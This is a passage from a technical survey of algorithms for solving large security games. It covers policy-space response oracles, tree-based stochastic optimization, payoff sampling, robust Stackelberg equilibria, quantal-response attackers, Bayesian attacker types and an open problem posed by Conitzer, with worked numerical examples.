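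If both players have 1.7 × 10¹³ strategies and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the gap between their best-response payoffs against each other's average strategies stays at 1/3 or more for the first 38 rounds. From then on, the gap after T rounds is at least 12.7/T, so reaching 0.001 takes at least 12,700 rounds. The game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the difficulty is in finding the right strategies, not in mixing them correctly.

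This bound applies to average strategies. Karmarkar and colleagues' algorithm can avoid it because it learns about the matrix as it runs and may return strategies it never played.

For a matrix without structure, however, the main obstacle is the size of each answer rather than the number of queries. With 17 trillion pure strategies on one side, the answer to a single query takes about 140 terabytes at 8 bytes a number. Karmarkar and colleagues say that their result does not immediately reduce running time or memory. In an additive security game with 100 targets, the same answer fits in 100 numbers, because the expected gain from striking each target determines the payoff of every attack.

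## Learned strategies and simulated payoffs

All the methods so far need a formula for the payoffs or a reliable way to find a best response. Some security problems have neither. In a police chase, both sides react to what they see, so a pure strategy has to include a response to every situation that might arise. In computer network defense, running a simulator many times may be the only way to learn how one strategy does against another.

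*GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models police officers chasing a criminal as a game on a road network. Both sides move at the same time, street by street. The criminal wins if he reaches an exit, and the police win if they get close enough to him or time runs out. Either side may or may not know where the other is. If the criminal chooses among four roads at each of ten intersections, the police could observe about a million routes, and a single pure strategy specifies their response to every one.

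### Training a best response

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a version of the double oracle method for such games. Its strategies are policies, usually neural networks that take in what a player has seen and return a probability for each available move. Each round has three steps:

1. Play every attacker policy found so far against every defender policy many times, and record the average payoffs in a small matrix.
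2. Solve that matrix for each player's best mix.
3. Hold one player's mix fixed and train a new policy against it, then do the same for the other player. Add both policies to the matrix.

Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a network plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to good results. This works here because a game against a fixed opponent is a single-player problem.

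If a PSRO round adds no strategies, training found nothing better, but better strategies may still exist, so the mixes may not be optimal. The exploitability bound for approximate oracles requires a known bound on how far each response is from the best one, which training doesn't provide.

### Neural fictitious self-play

In fictitious play, a method that Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly plays the best response to the opponent's average past behavior. Suppose a guard can protect only one of two targets, A worth 1 and B worth 2, and an attacker strikes one of them. The optimal defender strategy guards A a third of the time. If both players start at B and break ties in favor of B, the guard stays at B for four rounds and then moves to A for four. He has been at A half the time after eight rounds and a third of the time after twelve. His choice in any single round is a poor strategy,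 because an attacker who knew it would strike the other target. In a zero-sum game, however, each player's average play approaches an optimal strategy.

A table of past choices can store the average in this game, but not in a police chase. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (2016) therefore trains two networks for each player, without building a payoff matrix. One learns a best response to the opponent by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the player's own past best responses, so it approximates the average. During training, each player mostly uses the averaging network and sometimes the best-response network, so the opponent learns against something close to the average.

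Researchers adapted both approaches to road networks. NSG-NFSP (2021) and NSGZero (2022) build on neural fictitious self-play. Pre-trained PSRO (2023) and Grasper (2024) build on PSRO and save time by starting from policies trained in advance. When Zhuang and colleagues tested existing methods on their platform, performance fell on maps where streets take different times to travel. Most learning methods had assumed equal travel times.

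### Choosing a route one junction at a time

Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) do not use best responses in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*. They return to the game in which the defender places guards on streets and the attacker picks a route, neither seeing the other's choice. An attacker who reaches the target earns its value, and one who meets a guard loses the same amount.

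The TSO method trains one network for each player, both at the same time. The attacker's network builds a route one junction at a time, so it doesn't need a separate output for every route, as an ordinary network would. It takes the junctions visited so far as input and gives a probability for each neighboring junction, with zero for those already visited and those from which the attacker can no longer reach a target. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities along it. The defender's network places guards one at a time in the same way, so placing two guards with 150 possible streets each takes two choices among 150 instead of one among 22,500.

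The loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, comes from earlier work on smaller games by Meng and colleagues. Let x(k) be the probability of action k, and let τ be a small positive number:

```
r(k)  =  −(expected payoff of action k)  +  τ · log x(k)
g(k)  =  r(k)  −  average of r over the player's actions
loss  =  sum over both players and all their actions k of  g(k) · x(k)
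```

Training treats g(k) as a constant, so each step raises the probability of actions with negative g(k), which do better than average, and lowers the probability of the others. The strategy stops changing when g(k) is zero for every action.

The term with τ rewards randomness and keeps every probability above zero. At the resting point, x(k) is proportional to exp(payoff of k / τ), much like the weights in the multiplicative weights method. This point is an equilibrium of a slightly different game, so in the original game a player with N actions could still gain up to τ · ln(N) by switching. With 22,500 allocations and τ = 0.05, that is about 0.5, so τ has to shrink during training.

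Each branch probability in the tree affects every route through that branch, and TSO estimates the combined effect from a sample of routes. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the tree version has exactly the same stationary points as the original loss. They conclude that if the original method converges to an equilibrium, so does theirs, but the proof covers only the stationary points and does not show that training reaches one.

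Training can also get stuck. If a few lucky samples push one route's probability close to 1, the network barely responds to later evidence against that route. TSO therefore draws an action, excludes it, draws another, and learns only from the second. This multiplies the average update for an action with probability x by 1 − x, which biases the estimate but does not change the points where training can settle. In a test on the game with 22,500 allocations, training without this step ended at a worse solution.

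The researchers tested TSO on these networks:

| Junctions | Streets | Attacker's routes | Guards | Defender's allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 92 | 2 | 121 |
| 64 | 300 | 1,955 to 20,029 | 1 | 150 |
| 64 | 300 | 513 | 2 | 22,500 |
| 10,000 | 31,660 | too many to list | 1 | 31,660 |

On all but the largest network, they measured the duality gap, the difference U − L between the two limits in the double oracle method. TSO reached gaps similar to those of the original loss, and did so faster on the 64-junction networks. PSRO did far worse. On the smallest network, after two million sampled games, TSO reached a gap of 0.070 in 19 minutes, while PSRO reached 0.476 in 88 minutes.

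All these games are small enough to solve with the linear program from the first section, which would bring the gap to zero. They are used to test the method before applying it to larger games. On the smallest network, the final gap ranged from 0.028 to 0.302 depending on the training settings, namely τ and how quickly it shrank.

On the 10,000-junction network, Zhuang and colleagues could not list all the routes, so they simulated 1,000 games for each pairing of attacker and defender. TSO's attacker got past TSO's defender 75 percent of the time. All four attackers got past the PSRO defender and two untrained defenders at least 98.9 percent of the time. TSO produced a much better defender than PSRO did, after four days of training instead of two weeks. The evidence that training improved TSO's attacker is weak, because untrained attackers got past the same TSO defender about 72.5 percent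 of the time, and a difference of 2.5 points over 1,000 games could be chance.

With one guard, a stronger test could have shown exactly how often the best attacker gets through. An attacker then meets at most one checkpoint, so his chance of being caught is the sum of the coverage probabilities of the streets on his route. His best route is the one with the smallest sum, which standard shortest-path algorithms find quickly even with a limit of 100 streets.

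### Which payoffs to simulate

In network defense, the expensive part of PSRO is often filling in the matrix. With 14 policies on each side there are 196 entries, and each one takes several runs of the simulator. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only some entries and predict the others. Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, works as follows:

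1. Describe each policy by a short list of numbers, such as its typical behavior in 32 test situations.
2. Train three small neural networks on all the entries simulated so far, to predict a payoff from the two policies' descriptions. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement measures its uncertainty.
3. Solve 32 random variations of the matrix that reflect this uncertainty, and average the resulting mixes for each player.
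4. Score each missing entry by the defender's weight on its row, times the attacker's weight on its column, times the uncertainty. Simulate the entries with the highest scores.

Each policy's weight is three quarters of its probability in the averaged mix plus one quarter of its probability in an even mix, so no policy has zero weight. Suppose each player has ten policies. An entry scores 0.013 if its two policies have averaged probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and its uncertainty is 0.1. An entry whose policies never appear in the mixes scores 0.0006, even if its uncertainty is 1.

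The method picks an entry at random about 15 percent of the time. Without this step, an attack that looks weak in all 32 test situations could never be simulated, however dangerous it is in other situations. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule based only on the descriptions and past results can fail in this way.

They also sharpen the bound on the damage from errors in the matrix. The standard bound is twice the largest error. But if the attacker never plays a column, errors in it have no effect on what the defender could gain by switching. Let p and q be the computed mixes for the defender and the attacker, and let E(i, j) be the error in the defender's payoff. Then

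```
defender's possible gain  ≤  largest over i of ( sum over j of q(j) · |E(i, j)| )
                             +  sum over i and j of p(i) · q(j) · |E(i, j)|
```

Suppose the attacker plays three policies with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the errors in the worst row are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5. The weighted error is 0.032, so the defender could gain at most twice that, 0.064, by changing strategy. The standard bound is 1, which is the entire payoff range. Keeping the signs of the errors makes the weighted bound tighter. These bounds also hold in general-sum games, but they do not apply to Stackelberg commitments because they assume the opponent's mix stays fixed.

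Therefore, only the rows the defender plays and the columns the attacker plays need accurate values. In a 21 by 21 matrix where each player mixes two policies, that is 80 of the 441 entries. If each mixes 12, it is 360, so the saving is small.

Lanier and colleagues tested the method over 12 rounds of PSRO on artificial games with known payoffs. In one, a hidden number determines how strong each policy is, and the descriptions reveal it. The other is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. The table shows the most that either player could gain by switching, as a share of the payoff range:

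| Method | Simulator runs | Hidden-strength game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The second method, which is older, simulates the alternatives to whichever pair of policies currently looks most stable. Predicting the missing entries accounted for 62 percent of the improvement over random sampling, and choosing entries by score accounted for the rest. In the first game, the advantage over simulating every entry is not statistically significant.

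On two network simulators, the method found the least exploitable mixed strategies when the budget was smallest. One of them simulates a network of AI agents that an attacker can subvert with planted instructions. The matrices were only 6 by 6 and 7 by 7, and most entries were already known. On a third simulator, random noise was larger than the differences between payoffs, and the method had no advantage.

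The signed bound was four to six times tighter than the standard one across 240 runs. But it uses the true payoffs, which a defender with a partly simulated matrix does not have, although the paper's conclusion says the bounds need no access to them. Lanier and colleagues give a bound that a defender can compute, which assumes the best possible payoff for every alternative she has not simulated. It held in all 48 test runs, but its values were between 0.52 and 0.94 when the true figures were between 0.017 and 0.062. Most of the slack comes from noise, since each entry was the average of only four runs. To bring the bound down to 0.05 with 80 entries, the defender would need 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as it took to simulate the full matrix at four runs an entry.

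### What a learned attacker misses

Even if every payoff in the matrix is exact, the matrix covers only the policies already in it, and an attacker may find a policy outside it. A trained attacker gains at most as much as the best possible attacker, so exploitability measured with a trained attacker is a lower bound on the true exploitability. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), weak training can therefore make a defender strategy appear less exploitable than it is.

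Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much a trained opponent misses. They fixed a strategy and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning combined with search. In two small games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, neural networks found 86 to 97 percent of the true figure. They then tested three simple strategies in a simplified form of two-player no-limit poker and compared the results with a search method built for poker. The figures are what each opponent won per game, in big blinds:

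| Strategy tested | Best possible opponent | Trained opponent | Poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible winnings in a different case. All the results are valid lower bounds, so an evaluator can run several attackers and keep the highest result.

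Matches between strategies are less informative than worst-case losses. In Leduc poker, a policy trained for 100,000 games lost 0.72 per game to a near-optimal opponent. Its worst-case loss, averaged over the two seats, was 2.39 per game, about the same as the 2.37 for a player who moves at random. The win rates on the 10,000-junction network have the same weakness, because they were measured against only four attackers.

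For some chases, a program can compute an optimal opponent exactly. If both sides see everything, it can start from the positions in which the evader is caught and work backward to find how many moves the pursuers need to guarantee a capture from every other position. With two pursuers on a map of 100 junctions there are a million positions, but with five there are 10¹².

*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) uses such an evader to test pursuers on maps they had not trained on, including a 10 by 10 grid and the area around Times Square. Two pursuers with exact strategies always catch this evader, and two with learned strategies caught him more than 60 percent of the time. *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to pursuers with a limited view, who keep track of everywhere the evader could have gone since they last saw him. The evader sees everything and chooses his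 move after theirs. The *R2PS* pursuers did better on new maps than PSRO policies trained on those maps.

These success rates may still be higher than the worst case, because an optimal opponent does not necessarily exploit mistakes. In the 6 by 6 game from the first section, the attacker's optimal mix earns 3.2 against the even lottery, which equals the value of the game. Testing the lottery against that mix therefore does not reveal that an attacker who knew about the lottery would earn 5. Finding the worst case requires an evader who responds to the particular pursuers being tested.

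### Realistic games with known answers

Researchers can check a learning method against exact answers on games small enough to solve. *GUARD* supplies such games, built from public data. Its wildlife games place targets where tracking collars recorded elephants in Cameroon and Namibia. Its city games use hospitals, power stations and other facilities in New York, valued by type and nearby population. It includes exact solvers for Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, as well as several iterative methods such as double oracle. It can also supply target values for chases in GraphChase.

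Many earlier tests drew payoffs at random, which can make general-sum games far too easy for the defender. Suppose there are 10,000 targets, and a successful attack on each gives the attacker a random gain between 0 and 1 and the defender an unrelated random loss in the same range. About 100 targets are worth more than 0.99 to the attacker, and the least harmful of these probably causes the defender a loss of only about 0.01. She can steer him to that target by covering each of the other 99 or so with a probability of at most 1 percent, which takes no more than one guard in total.

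The same effect appears in *GUARD*'s experiments. In a game based on Manhattan's Chinatown in which patrols cover several targets, the defender's payoff was −0.408 and her strategy mixed 14 allocations. With random payoffs, her payoff rose to between −0.03 and −0.01, and she needed only one or two allocations on average. Among zero-sum games, however, the realistic ones needed smaller mixes than the random ones, and the iterative methods converged faster on them.

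The ready-made games last only seven to nine time steps, because longer games would have too many patrol paths for the matrix. Researchers can use them to find errors in a learned strategy on a small map, but not to bound its exploitability on a map too large to solve.

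## When the players' goals differ or the attacker's type is unknown

The error guarantees for rounding, sampling and early stopping mostly fail in general-sum games, because a small error can make the attacker switch targets, and the switch may matter far more to the defender than to the attacker.

Suppose there is one guard and two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 1 from either target if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses 1 if the attacker succeeds at A and 10 if the attacker succeeds at B.

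| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Attacker's payoff from A | Attacker's payoff from B | He strikes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A | −0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A, by the tie-breaking rule | −0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | B | −5.10 |

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the middle row. Moving 0.01 of coverage from A to B lowers the defender's payoff by 0.01, and moving the same amount from B to A lowers it by 4.6. The optimum often lies on such a boundary because the defender wants as much coverage as possible at the target the attacker will strike, so she adds coverage there until another target becomes equally attractive to him.

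### What this does to rounding, sampling and early stopping

Comb sampling is safe because it keeps every target's coverage exactly as planned. Methods that round and then repair are unsafe. For example, if a repair step cancels a few patrols and B's coverage falls from 0.50 to 0.49 while A's stays the same, the attacker moves to B.

If the defender draws a fixed list of 100 daily assignments from the optimal strategy, the list fails 46 percent of the time because it puts the guard at A on more than 50 days. She can count the days and correct the list before using it, but an attacker who estimates the coverage by watching for 100 days makes errors of the same size, which she cannot correct.

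Stopping early can also make a bad strategy look good. Suppose a double oracle program stops when the attacker could gain no more than 0.01 by switching targets. With coverage of 0.505 at A and 0.495 at B, it could stop with the attacker at A and report a defender payoff of −0.495. But the attacker's best response is B, which gives the defender −5.05. Column generation is less prone to this error because each of its linear programs requires the chosen target to be a best response. An unfinished run then gives a worse strategy, but the payoff it reports is accurate apart from ties and the solver's tolerance, typically about one millionth.

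In *Approximation Algorithm for Security Games with Costly Resources*, a talk on joint work with Conitzer and Munagala, Bhattacharya (2011) says this jump is why approximation algorithms had been of little use in these games. They instead fix a minimum coverage for every target and buy the cheapest resources that achieve it. The cost then changes gradually, and a fast algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest solution. The same difficulty arises outside security. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), which studies control problems with several followers, warns that many numerical methods may be invalid when the leader uses an approximate strategy.

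### The price of a safety margin

The simplest repair is to make the preferred target better for the attacker by a margin δ. In the linear program for target t*, the constraint for every other target t becomes

```
A(t)  +  δ  ≤  A(t*)
```

In the example, this sets A's coverage to 0.5 − δ/2 and the defender's payoff to −0.5 − δ/2. A margin of 0.02 lowers her payoff by 0.01, and a margin of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Her payoff never has to drop by more than 0.41, because covering B 10/11 of the time limits her loss to 0.91 whatever the attacker does.

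*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) bounds this loss for general games. The bound depends on the inducibility gap Δ, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others. (The paper also prints a formula for Δ with the maximum and minimum in the wrong order, which could never be positive.) If δ is smaller than Δ, protecting against every response within δ of the follower's best lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ of the leader's payoff range.

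In the proof, the leader plays the original optimum with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and otherwise the strategy that most favors the action she wants the follower to take. In the example, Δ is 1 because a guard who is always at B makes A better for the attacker by 1. For a margin of 0.02, she plays equal coverage 98 percent of the time and guards B the other 2 percent, which gives coverage of 0.49 at A and 0.51 at B. The bound allows a loss of 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.01.

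The defender does not always need to make one target more attractive than every other by a margin. If we add a third target, C, identical to A, and keep the single guard, then with δ = 0.1, steering the attacker to A alone gives the defender −0.733. But she is indifferent between attacks on A and C, so she only has to make B unattractive, which gives her −0.7. A robust Stackelberg equilibrium allows for this because it maximizes the leader's worst payoff over all responses within δ of the follower's best.

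The extra freedom makes the defender's strategy harder to compute. The solver has to search over which actions may stay within δ of the best, and n actions have 2ⁿ subsets. Gan and colleagues prove that getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, though they also give an approximation algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the strategy that assumes the worst possible response are easier to compute, but in one of their games both fall short of the best robust payoff by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

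Security games with guards who can go anywhere avoid this hardness if there is one type of attacker with one strike. To test whether the defender can guarantee herself a payoff of D:

1. For each target, find the coverage at which a strike there would give her D. Use zero if she would get at least D with no guard, and set the target aside if even full coverage would not achieve it.
2. Let R be the attacker's highest payoff over the remaining targets at those coverages.
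3. Give each target the smaller of two amounts: its coverage from step 1, or the coverage that holds the attacker to R − δ.
4. D is achievable if no target needs coverage above 1 and the total is at most the number of guards.

Each test takes time proportional to the number of targets, and binary search finds the largest achievable D. In the two-target game with δ = 0.1 and D = −0.55, target A needs coverage of 0.45, so R is 0.55. Target B would need 0.945 in step 1, but coverage of 0.55 is enough to hold the attacker's expected payoff there to 0.45. The two coverages add up to exactly 1.

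The same idea covers uncertain payoffs. In interval models, the defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs and optimizes against the worst case. If his gain from each unguarded target lies anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05, she needs coverage of 0.475 at A and 0.525 at B, and her payoff falls to −0.525. According to Gan and colleagues, computing the best strategy against an uncertain payoff matrix is also NP-hard for general games.

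### Ties that no small adjustment can break

The defender can usually break a tie her way by shifting a little coverage. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that this can be impossible when guards follow schedules. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
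|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | −1 / 1 | −2 / 2 | −3 / 3 | −8 / 4 |
| Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | 1 / −1 | 100 / 0 | 2 / −2 | 30 / −3 |

If the guard takes each schedule half the time, the attacker expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from the fourth. Under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he picks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But if the guard covers the first three targets slightly less often, the attacker's best choice is target 3, and if the guard covers them slightly more often, it is target 1. In both cases, the defender's payoff is about 0. Target 2 is never strictly best because the same schedule covers all three targets.

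The defender can reliably get about 8.79 at best. The guard covers the first three targets with probability just above 9/14, which makes the attacker strictly prefer target 4.

Guo and colleagues repair the method by solving a small linear program for each target to find the largest margin by which the defender can make it the attacker's best choice. They discard the targets whose margin is zero and run an existing algorithm, such as ASPEN, on the rest. Targets that always look identical to the attacker need to stay together as a group. In their tests, the repair added almost nothing to the running time. They also tested 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the ordinary solution overstated the payoff the defender could guarantee in 18 to 38 percent of the games, and a strategy with a better guarantee existed in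 4 to 14 percent.

The problem disappears if a guard may skip any target on a schedule and the target the attacker is supposed to strike has some coverage to remove.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Quantal response models replace the attacker's best response with a probability for each target:

```
P(t)  =  exp(λ · A(t))  /  sum over all targets s of exp(λ · A(s))
```

When λ is zero he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect best response. The defender's payoff no longer jumps, because a small change in coverage changes the probabilities only slightly. In the two-target game the best strategies are:

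| λ | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.91 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.74 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.54 |
| Perfect best response | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Equal coverage gives the defender −2.75 for every finite λ, because an indifferent attacker strikes B half the time. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues generalize this in *Beyond Best Response* (2026), showing that the strong Stackelberg value of a strategy exceeds the defender's payoff against a nearly perfectly rational attacker by the difference between her best and average payoffs across the tied targets. Here that difference is −0.5 − (−2.75) = 2.25.

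The defender doesn't need to know λ precisely to benefit. If she plans for λ = 10 and the attacker responds perfectly, she gets −0.70. If λ is really 3, she gets −1.23, which is worse than the −0.91 she could have had but much better than −2.75.

Rahman and colleagues tested the approach on decoy placement in two computer networks with real software vulnerabilities, the larger of which had 16 nodes. In one version of the game, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender from −63.1 to −91.7, and the Stackelberg value was about 17 points too high. Optimizing against a quantal attacker improved the defender's payoff by 46 to 175 percent in all 144 scenarios in which she misjudged his rationality. The attackers were simulated, so the results show robustness to errors in the model, not how real intruders behave.

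Because the payoff is smooth, a program can follow its gradient, but the payoff is not concave, so the program can stop at a local optimum. Rahman and colleagues started from 50 random points. At least 49 of the runs converged each time, and repeated solves agreed to within 0.01. This took less than a second. The formula's denominator sums over every possible attack, and there can be too many to list if the attacker strikes several targets at once. When payoffs are additive, the recursion from the multiplicative weights method computes the sum without listing the attacks.

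The problem can be hard even when the response is smooth. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies players who dislike uncertain payoffs. Suppose a poacher earns 1 at site A in dry weather and 1 at site B in wet weather, each equally likely, and nothing otherwise. Under one standard risk measure, either site alone is worth 0.38 to him, while an even mixture of the two averages 0.5 in either weather and is worth 0.5. Because a mixture can be strictly best, solving one linear program per target no longer works.

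Sinha gives two conditions under which the attacker always has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the defender's strategy. One restricts the risk measure, and the other rules out tied actions with redundant payoffs. Even then, approximating the defender's best payoff to within some fixed constant is NP-hard. In tests with a one-hour limit, an exact program and a gradient method found strategies of similar quality on small and medium games, and neither was consistently better on the largest.

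### When both sides have too many strategies

Xu's theorem shows that a fast best-response algorithm is enough to solve a security game, but it covers only attackers who pick one target. If the attacker chooses a route or a set of targets, there are too many attacker strategies to solve a linear program for each. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) found one class of games where fast best responses still help and another where they do not.

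The solvable class is what they call incentive games. The leader spreads one unit of tax over a set of items, the follower chooses a permitted set of items, and the leader may also offer a discount on particular sets. In their example, a traveler goes from s to t through a network with these route costs:

| Route | Cost before tax | With 0.4 on road s–a and 0.6 on road b–t | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
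| s, a, b, t | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| s, b, t | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| s, a, t | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Without discounts the leader can collect at most 0.6. If she discounts the route through both a and b by 0.2, that route also costs 3.8, and she collects 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Their algorithm solves a linear program with one unknown per item and one constraint per permitted set. It then offers just enough discount on the set that the follower would choose if there were no taxes. This takes polynomial time under three structural conditions:

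- The tax and the discount are pure transfers between the players.
- Every other payoff is a sum over single items.
- A fast algorithm can find the follower's best set for any taxes. For routes, this is a shortest-path algorithm.

A defender can rarely pay an attacker to choose a particular target, so few security games fit.

In the hard class, both players choose a matching, which is a set of links in a network with no node in common. The follower wants his matching to overlap with the leader's. The leader wants hers to overlap with the links produced when a fixed rule replaces each link in his with another. Fast algorithms can find each player's best response, which is a maximum-weight matching, so a zero-sum game with this structure would be easy to solve. But Blum and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the leader's best payoff.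 Their best algorithm guarantees one-twelfth of that payoff.

### Several types of attacker

A defender may not know whether she faces a thief or a terrorist. A Bayesian game assigns each type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability. If the game is written as an ordinary matrix, each row has to specify a target for every type, so the number of rows is the number of targets raised to the power of the number of types. With 100 targets, two types give 10,000 rows and five give 10 billion.

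If the game against each type is zero-sum, the defender can avoid this expansion. Her linear program needs one coverage probability per target and one value per type, or 105 unknowns for 100 targets and five types. In a general-sum game she has to decide which target each type should strike. Suppose that half the attackers in the two-target game are as before, and the other half gain 2 from B instead of 1:

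| First type strikes | Second type strikes | Coverage of B required | Defender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | at least 2/3 | −0.67 |
| A | B | between 1/2 and 2/3 | −2 |
| B | B | at most 1/2 | −5 |
| B | A | impossible | none |

Paruchuri and colleagues' solver, DOBSS, uses a separate set of yes-or-no variables for each attacker type, because a type's best response does not depend on what the other types do. With five types and 100 targets, it needs 500 of these variables instead of a matrix with 10 billion rows. It may still have to search a huge number of combinations.

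*Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) proves that finding the defender's best strategy to commit to is NP-hard when the attacker's type is unknown, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if guards can go anywhere and each type has a single strike. It also holds when payoffs are small numbers, unlike Korzhyk's hardness result for a single attacker with several strikes.

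Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each variable has a "true" target and a "false" target, and there are as many guards as variables. To make a variable true, the defender always guards its "false" target and leaves the other open. Three groups of attacker types keep her to this plan:

- One type per variable target strikes a bonus target, worth 1 to the defender, if its own target always has a guard.
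- One type per variable does her enormous damage if both of that variable's targets have some coverage.
- One type per clause does the same if all the targets that would satisfy the clause have some coverage.

The formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" gives a game with eight equally likely attacker types and two guards. The defender can earn 2/8 by guarding the "false" targets of x and y. With n variables and m clauses, she can earn n/(3n + m) exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

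### Conitzer's open problem

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium applies when the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy. Each attacker type plays a best response to the defender's strategy, and she plays a best response to the mixture of types. In the two-type game, she still covers B two thirds of the time. The first type always strikes A, and the second strikes B with probability 2/11, which makes a guard equally useful at both targets. Her payoff is −0.91 instead of −0.67, because the attacker no longer breaks every tie in her favor. Her coverage here is the same as under the best commitment, but in Bayesian security games the equilibrium and commitment strategies generally differ.

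Li and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such an equilibrium. Like the 2011 algorithm of Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr for several strikes, it starts with no guards and adds them in fractions. With several types, it also has to work out which type should move to which target as coverage rises, and it solves network flow problems to do so. They show that this is hard to avoid, because any method for these equilibria can also solve minimum-cost matching problems. Li and colleagues also state that players who take their strategies from different equilibria still end up in one, as in the games with several strikes. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, writes only that this appears to hold in generic games, meaning those without exact coincidences among the payoffs and probabilities. With such coincidences it can fail. Suppose there are three equally likely types, three targets and one guard,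 who saves the defender the same amount at any target that is attacked. The table gives each type's payoffs, guarded / unguarded:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 / 2 | −3 / 3 | −1 / 0 |
| Second type | −3 / 3 | 0 / 2 | −1 / 0 |
| Third type | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 4 / 5 |

If the guard splits its time between targets 1 and 2, each type strikes the target with its own number. If the guard is always at target 3, the first two types swap targets. Every target is struck a third of the time in both cases, so any coverage is a best response for the defender, and both pairs of strategies are equilibria. But if the defender splits the guard between targets 1 and 2 while the types play the second equilibrium, the first type gets an average of 0 from striking target 2, when it would have got 1 from target 1.

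The algorithm of Li and colleagues needed few rounds in their experiments, but the only proven limit on the number of rounds is exponential. In October 2026, Conitzer posted the question of whether any algorithm can find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of these games in polynomial time, which he had first written up for a research program in 2015. In Bayesian security games, finding an optimal commitment is NP-hard, but finding an equilibrium may be easy. In a game given as an explicit matrix, by contrast, an optimal commitment can be found in polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard.

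The question still appeared to be open in early December 2026. Li and colleagues could find neither a polynomial bound for their algorithm nor a family of games that makes it slow.
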